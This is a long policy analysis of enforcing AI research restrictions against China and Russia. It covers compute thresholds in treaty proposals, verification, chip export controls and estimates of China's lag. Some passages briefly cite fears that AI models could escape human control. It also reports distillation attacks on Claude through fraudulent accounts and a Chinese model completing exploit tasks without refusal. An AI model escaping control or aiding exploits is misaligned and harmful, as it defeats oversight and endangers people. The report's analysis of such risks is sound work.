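# Can AI research restrictions be enforced against China and Russia?

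## What an AI research restriction is and how it could reach a foreign state

An AI research restriction is a rule that limits how far or how fast people may develop artificial intelligence. A government might cap the computing power used to build a new model, forbid work on certain training methods, or hold back finished models from release. Most supporters of such rules fear that companies will build systems too capable for anyone to control, and want development to wait until safety research has caught up. The United States and China do most of the frontier work, meaning work on models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Russia does much less.

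The usual objection is that a rule made in Washington, London or Brussels has no jurisdiction over laboratories in China and Russia, so it would slow only the West. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) state this in its starkest form in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because it would have the force of law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. People who favor slowing down share part of this worry. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China.

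The objection is legally correct, but a Western rule can still have an effect abroad. The size of that effect depends a good deal on what the rule restricts.

### What a restriction can target

Most published proposals start with the size of training runs. During training, a developer builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. An operation of that size attracts regulators because it is expensive and hard to hide.

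A government can also restrict who may own chips, where they may be kept, and how many a factory may make. The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The text appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Barnett co-wrote the draft, so his paper is not an independent endorsement of it. Member states would have 120 days to move every sizable cluster of AI chips into declared facilities (data centers reported to the other parties) and would update the register at least every 90 days. The parties could also cap yearly chip production to prevent any state from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

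Limits on training and on chips become less effective if research continues, because better methods get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing required falls by a factor of three each year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. If a dangerous model needs ten times the permitted computing today, it will fit within the limit in about two years at the lowest rate and in about seven months at the highest. Progress also comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

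For this reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading a training run over scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing any research the treaty body had prohibited, though the line between ordinary computer science and restricted research is hard to draw.

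The last target is deployment, which means releasing a model, selling access to it, or running it. Rules on deployment are the easiest to adopt politically, including in China. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Beijing has sent officials from its internet regulator and its planning commission into Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. Such limits do less than they seem to, partly because a laboratory that holds back a release can keep building in the meantime, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. Also, once a dangerous model exists, a few chips are enough to run it. The parameters of the leading open-weight models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte, and Barnett considers proving that every copy has been deleted an unsolved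 problem.

### Counting compute, and where proposals draw the line

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule bans a training run or requires a license or monitoring.

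An H100 works twice as fast with coarser 8-bit numbers, but in practice a training run uses perhaps half of a chip's capacity, so the effective speed is still about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen such chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations in a day. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring of training runs, and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which it bans them. Because reaching the banned level would take that long, the draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents to remain outside the declared facilities.

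*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development through its hardware and finds that only four specify a threshold. These are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Some also limit the speed of a cluster, in FLOP per second. The H100 figures in brackets are conversions at the chip's 16-bit speed.

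| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on a cluster of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s), banned above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
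| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s), banned above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

The strictest ban and the loosest differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that unsettled Western markets in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI limit would forbid China from repeating that training run. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, a Chinese laboratory could in principle get a license for a run 250 times as large.

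The threshold also determines how much hardware a state would have to hide in order to cheat. On the assumptions above, a state that wanted to cross the threshold within six months would need about 64 hidden H100s if it were set at 10^24 FLOP, about 640 at 10^25, and about 64,000 at 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can find most unconcealed facilities down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but far fewer below that size. A high threshold is therefore much easier to police, but it permits much more dangerous training. Scher and colleagues accept the harder policing of a low threshold because they want a safety margin. With the methods of 2025, a secret run just over 10^24 FLOP would have produced nothing better than models that were already public, so the first small breach would not be the catastrophe that the treaty exists to prevent. That margin shrinks each year as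 algorithms improve.

### Three routes to a foreign state

Governments can extend an AI research restriction to a state that hasn't adopted it by denying that state the inputs it needs, getting it to agree to limits that others can verify, or coercing it.

Denial comes closest to answering the objection about jurisdiction. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviews the US government's legal tools for shaping AI. It classes export controls, investment screening and visa rules as domestic because they constrain the hiring, fundraising and strategy of American firms. In that sense, an export control on chips binds Western companies, but it still reaches a laboratory in Beijing because the laboratory wants to buy those companies' chips.

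A country that wants to deny another state AI chips needs partners, because no single country makes everything that goes into one. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, and the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, did not sign. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

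Restricting AI research by consent requires more of the other side and could achieve more. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for each side only if it has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. The procedures that provide this confidence are called verification. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China would at first govern alone, each with a veto, and inspectors from both would have to approve any training run between the two thresholds before it began. Diplomacy is still far from such an arrangement. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but VOA reported that it was still not operational by mid-November.

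Dodge and Hochberg consider this route unworkable. They argue that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are ill-suited to inspections or ceilings, and that the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. The second point is a good argument against rules on use but a much weaker one against a limit on training, because inspectors would be looking for thousands of chips in a building rather than judging how a model is used. On trust, the history of nuclear arms control supports Barnett, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties while deeply distrusting each other. Dodge and Hochberg read the Soviet record differently, as a case of one side obeying and the other cheating. They do think the West can hold China back by restricting its access to lithography tools and advanced packaging, so they object far more to restrictions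 that need China's consent than to denying it technology.

Coercion covers any measure that makes continuing the research harder or more damaging, from sanctions and visa bans to sabotage and air strikes. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and let states escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Barnett explicitly says that extreme cases might call for military force, which would be much riskier against a state with nuclear weapons.

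Serious proposals combine the routes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, assumes a treaty among China and the members of NATO, with pressure on all other states to sign. Russia would start outside the treaty, which leaves open whether China and the West together could make it comply by cutting off its inputs or applying pressure. The paper also describes an arrangement in which the signatories jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. A state that joined this arrangement would be agreeing once to let others cut off its inputs later.

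### Four meanings of "enforced"

People who argue over whether a restriction is enforceable often mean different things by "enforceable". A measure can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so the following sections assess each measure in all four senses.

In the strongest sense, enforcement means preventing the state from doing what the restriction forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten use this standard, under which any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. Somebody then has to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and make sure that the monitored chips do nothing prohibited, and the effort fails if even one sufficiently large cluster stays hidden.

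Delay is a weaker result but may still be worthwhile. A chip embargo that delays China by two years is enough if Western governments need two years to agree on safety rules, but not if they need twenty. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. They estimate that a country would need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them. They accept a shorter delay in their own draft, which keeps both so that the chips can still do useful work.

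A violation may also be detected in time, meaning early enough for the others to act. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days, so an inspector who visits once a year will find the model already finished. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses game theory to model a pause between two rival countries and finds that the time available to detect a violation and act shrinks as the pause goes on. This happens because compute keeps growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which the others stopped. In Gan's worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same problem would arise in any pause that let chip stocks grow.

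Finally, a state may be deterred, meaning that it could break the rule but chooses not to. Barnett says this requires states to believe both that others will detect a violation and that consequences will follow. Imperfect detection can be enough. In the simplest model, a government holds back when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the harm from the penalty, exceeds what it expects to gain. A 30 percent chance of being caught therefore deters if the harm is more than about three and a third times the gain. But a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will value the gain very highly. It may also doubt that anyone would impose the penalty, in which case even perfect surveillance would not stop it.

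## What happens if only Western states stop

If the United States and its allies halted frontier training and China did not, the time Chinese laboratories needed to catch up would depend on how far behind they were at the start and how fast they could progress without American models to follow. Researchers have measured the gap many times, but nobody has measured how fast China would progress alone, because no leading country has ever stopped. Most of the disagreement over a unilateral pause comes from different guesses about that speed. Russia hardly affects the outcome because its laboratories do so little frontier work.

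### How far behind Chinese models are

The longest series comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which developers offer only through their own services. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months. This gap is a fairly good proxy for China's lag, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and Alibaba's closed model of April 2026 scored slightly below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. But the scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini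 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Its confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs the models itself. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and treats the chance of success as depending on the difference between the two. In April 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied two months. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and the list included private ones that developers could not have trained on. On one of the private tests, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*,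 many laboratories, including American ones, buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind, which is a likely reason for such differences.

By June the gap was somewhat smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

Chinese models are even closer to the frontier in hacking. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and just under seven on the network attacks, though the evidence for the second figure is thinner. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, its US counterpart,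 also found a four-month lag on cyber tasks.

Both comparisons, however, set GLM-5.2 against models older than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out three months after those two. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. It got through 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated corporate break-in, against 28.5 for the American leaders, though it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

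For a decision about pausing, the lag in months between US and Chinese models is a more useful measure than the percentage gap in their scores, which depends heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were 3 points apart on a mathematics contest that both had nearly mastered and 34 points apart on the program-rewriting test. Some widely quoted percentages suggest that the gap is very small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) quotes the report's figure of 2.7 percent for March. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent on a benchmark called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

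The gap has probably widened since the summer. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the lag could reach nine. The nine-month figure is a high projection. Tom's Hardware starts from a September estimate of three to six months, and a lag can grow by at most one month per month, so Chinese laboratories would have had to make no progress to be nine months behind by the end of November.

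The evidence therefore supports a lag of between four and seven months for late 2026, with the upper figure better supported for general ability.

### How Western progress reaches Chinese laboratories

China stays this close with far less computing power. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times the 5.8 × 10^24 that China's Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on the ECI.

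Better algorithms account for part of this. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 1.7 between the two releases. At the highest estimate Barnett cites, it would have fallen by a factor of 7, which is still less than 11. The remainder may be partly an estimation error, since Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but it would also be expected if the follower learns from the leader and avoids the leader's failed experiments.

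Published papers are the oldest channel. The transformer spread to laboratories everywhere because its inventors at Google published a description of it. A laboratory can also learn from the fact that a method works, which spares it from searching through methods that don't. OpenAI showed its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

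Open-weight models once gave laboratories outside the frontier companies a free starting point, but American releases no longer offer China much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), below the 145.8 of an open-weight model Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. A Western ban on publishing weights would therefore do little to slow China's leading developers.

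Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States, but they are exceptions, according to figures Qian collects. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and the shortage of chips leaves their researchers less room to try out ideas.

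Theft could close the gap fastest, because copying the weights of the best American model would give the thief its full ability at once, without a training run. A thief who stole only the training methods would still need the chips to use them. Under a Western halt, the best existing model would remain the best for longer, so a thief would have more time to steal it and the copy would take longer to go out of date.

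### How much distillation explains

The channel that Western companies complain about most is distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is over doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar charge against Chinese developers, calling the activity aggressive, malicious and targeted.

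Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this accusation. DeepSeek, one of the companies it accuses, sells a competing service for much less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's chief executive also argues publicly for keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, and the accusation supports that policy. The figures could still be accurate, but they are Anthropic's own count of traffic that only it can see. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation produced their progress.

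Even if Anthropic's count is exact, the number of exchanges does not show how much a model gained from them. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, about 1 percent of the total, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*. Two months after the accusation, CAISI rated DeepSeek's new model the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On the known figures, heavier copying does not correspond to higher capability, though DeepSeek may have used accounts that Anthropic never found or gained more from each answer.

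Outside analysts are also cautious. Just Security cites the view from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that large-scale distillation may "partly explain" how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with much less compute. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence credits growing expertise and skill at fitting models to the hardware available in China.

Kimi K3 may be evidence for the opposite view. It did much worse at hacking than at other work, and The Decoder, a German technology site, suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. But a model would show the same weakness if its developer had simply neglected hacking.

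In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation, and the gap appears to have grown afterwards. But the US government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it had lost access to computing. Since both changes came at about the same time, nobody can yet tell how much each contributed to the slowdown.

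### How long catching up would take

If the follower is L months behind when the leader stops, it has to make up L months of progress at the frontier's previous pace. If it moves at a fraction f of that pace, it catches up after L/f months.

| Lag when the West stops | Months to parity at f = 1 | At f = 0.5 | At f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 28 |

The result is more sensitive to the speed (f) than to the lag (L). Using the longer lag instead of the shorter one increases the time by 75 percent, while dropping from full to quarter speed quadruples it.

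Even if the four-month lag is accurate, it probably understates how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that stopped. The lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but the follower would have to cover the remaining distance, which is longer if the leader has just jumped ahead. Edwards and Emberson's average lag of four months corresponded to a gap of 8 index points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. For example, yaroslavvb (2026) reports in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already had 60.

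These measurements also count a model only once it is publicly released. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). When the strongest American models have not yet been released, the gap is larger than these measurements suggest.

### Whether China would keep its pace

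People who oppose a unilateral stop usually assume that f stays close to 1. China has its own researchers and companies, and DeepSeek is increasingly able to run on Chinese chips. If f does stay close to 1, the United States would lose its lead in four to seven months and fall further behind every month it stayed out. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to a treaty that only one side obeys applies fully here, since under a unilateral halt the other side has not even been asked to promise anything.

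Losing the lead would also change who sets safety practices at the frontier. Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, and nobody can withdraw a published model or monitor its use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. If developers with these practices took the lead, anyone with enough chips to run a model could gain access to the most dangerous capabilities. Defenders now have some months with the strongest closed models before comparable open ones appear, and they would lose that head start during a Western halt.

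Supporters of a stop reply that f would fall, because much of China's speed comes from following American work. Without new American results, Chinese laboratories would have to find out for themselves which methods work, including by running the experiments that fail. That takes a lot of computing power, which is what they lack most. Qian also doubts that the advantages people often cite would carry China past the United States. Abundant electricity cannot replace missing chips, and laboratories in both countries train their models largely on the same internet text, which is mostly Western.

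A Western halt would not slow Chinese laboratories all at once, though. American models would still be better than Chinese ones on the day of the halt, and if their owners kept selling access, Chinese laboratories could go on learning from them until they caught up. Published papers would also remain available. Chinese progress would slow most after that point, when the laboratories had nobody left to copy. Both sides of the argument could therefore be right about different periods.

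If the United States halted for two years with a seven-month lead and China kept moving at full speed, China would draw level after seven months and finish 17 months ahead. If China caught up at full speed but then slowed to a quarter of that pace, it would finish about four months ahead. The United States would lose its lead in both cases, but in the second it could plausibly regain it after resuming work. Cutting off foreign access to existing models at the start of the halt would also slow China's catch-up phase, but it would cost the companies revenue.

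A stop could also raise f. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Most of them have stayed because American laboratories offer better pay, more chips and work at the frontier, and a stop would take away at least the frontier work. Even a small number of departures would matter, because DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and would double in size if one in twenty of Anthropic's employees moved there.

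Capital might move as well. The market value of Z.ai rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, although it had earned only $105 million in revenue the year before. Chinese companies like it would be an obvious alternative for investors shut out of American frontier work. Whether money and talent could speed up training depends on how many chips China can get. A Western halt would help China a good deal if it left idle American chips available to rent abroad.

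If chip controls hold and most researchers stay where they are, f probably stays fairly high until parity and then drops. In that case, a unilateral halt of a year or more would very likely end the United States' lead.

How bad that is depends on which risk one fears. During the 4 to 28 months before parity, the most capable AI in the world would not improve. People who think any country's next model could escape control would see that delay as the purpose of the policy, while people who mainly fear Chinese military or political dominance would see it as the time left before a defeat.

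### Spending part of the lead

Governments can slow research for a while instead of halting it, and keep some of the lead. If the leader starts L months ahead and moves at a fraction s of its former pace for D months, while the follower moves at a fraction f of that former pace, the remaining lead is L − (f − s) × D months. With a seven-month lead and a follower at full speed (f = 1), six months at half speed would leave the United States four months ahead. A six-month halt would leave it one month ahead.

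When f equals 1, a partial slowdown gains no more time in total than a full stop. Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and wants to keep three months of it. It can stop for four months or go at half speed for eight, and either way it gives up four months of progress. Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead is based on this case.

The limit is looser if the follower depends on the leader. At f = 0.5, the United States could halt for eight months before its lead shrank to three months. If it instead slowed to a quarter of its old pace, it could continue for 16 months and would forgo 12 months of progress. If Chinese laboratories could advance only by copying American results, f would fall along with s and the lead would not shrink. Amodei's limit is therefore too strict for a dependent rival, though it is correct for an independent one. To find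 out which kind of rival it faces, a government could begin with a modest slowdown, which is far easier to reverse than a long halt, and measure the gap every month.

The United States would still have to decide how much of its lead to keep. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer, but in practice they seemed to want the largest lead possible. A government that thinks this way will respond to a larger lead by trying to extend it further, and will never be willing to use any of it to slow down.

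## Export controls on chips and chip-making tools to China

Without American models to follow, how fast Chinese laboratories could advance would depend largely on how many chips they can get. The United States has tried to limit that number since October 2022 with export controls, which are national rules that forbid, or require a license for, the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers. The US government adopted these controls to keep its lead in AI, not to enforce a limit on research. But denial is the only one of the three routes that governments have tried on China at full scale, so the record of these controls is the best evidence of what denial can achieve.

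### How a chip is scored and who needs a license

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a license. It scores AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip usually works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its score is about the same at every length.

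The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, so its score is the same. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368.

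| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US policy on exports to China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Denied by default |

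A data-center chip needs a license if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. To stop manufacturers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also divides the TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters and controls weaker chips if the result, called performance density, is high. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below these thresholds. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, and these rules would require a license if its TPP reached 2,400 or its density reached 3.2.

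TPP does not measure memory performance. A chip running a trained model spends much of its time reading from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100, although its TPP is only 15 percent as high. The H20 is therefore poor for training models but good for running them.

The license requirement covers sales to Macau and to the 22 states under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. It also covers sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore need a license too.

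Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, where US export law would not normally apply. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some of these. The rule still applies after the first sale, so a dealer in Malaysia who resells Nvidia servers to Shenzhen without a license breaks US law.

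Companies do most of the checking on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to certify the chip's performance and the buyer's security procedures, and an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers for banned users. BIS can verify these statements, but after delivery it depends heavily on what the buyer tells it.

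### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections but not the processors, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection-speed test and added the density test. The agency also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on its Entity List of restricted companies. Foreign factories have since needed an American license to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024, the agency's *Foreign-Produced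 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and to more kinds of chip-making equipment, including some made abroad.

The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, which would have sorted all countries into three tiers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it gave each country in the middle tier a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips. The rule would also have controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

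Policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20 chip by requiring a license, and in July it promised to grant licenses. In September it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later it suspended this Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026. In return, China paused its export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

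In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. A January 2026 rule then replaced automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits. China could receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers did, and no sale could delay an American order.

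BIS has approved the sale of a large number of AI chips to China, but few seem to have arrived. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, had permission to buy a combined 272,000. A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) found that approved orders for some of the largest buyers were still marked "not shipped".

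Washington has since tightened the rules again. On November 19, BIS began restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers in other countries. It also began requiring licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

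By December, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China, though the rule that permits the sale still stands. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that month that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell-class chips from China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making tools. The bills are likely to pass because Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century. A president can now trade the controls away, which C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) identifies as a weakness of the present system. The bills would make that harder.

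### The supply chain that makes denial possible

The United States can deny China advanced chips because several steps in making them depend on only a few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. The Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's, and mounts them and their memory on a shared base.

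The third chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips need. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the current generations in large quantities.

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses an older type of lithography and exposes the same layer several times to print finer lines than the older machines were built to print. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment, so more chips are defective. SMIC bought most of these older machines legally from ASML, which still expects to earn about 20 percent of its revenue in China this year.

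The machines also need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce the output of China's existing factories. An earlier version of the Match Act included such a ban. Eastland reports that the current text only requires companies to get American permission before servicing restricted tools, and that it gives allies time to negotiate before Washington imposes its rules on their companies.

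### Smuggled chips

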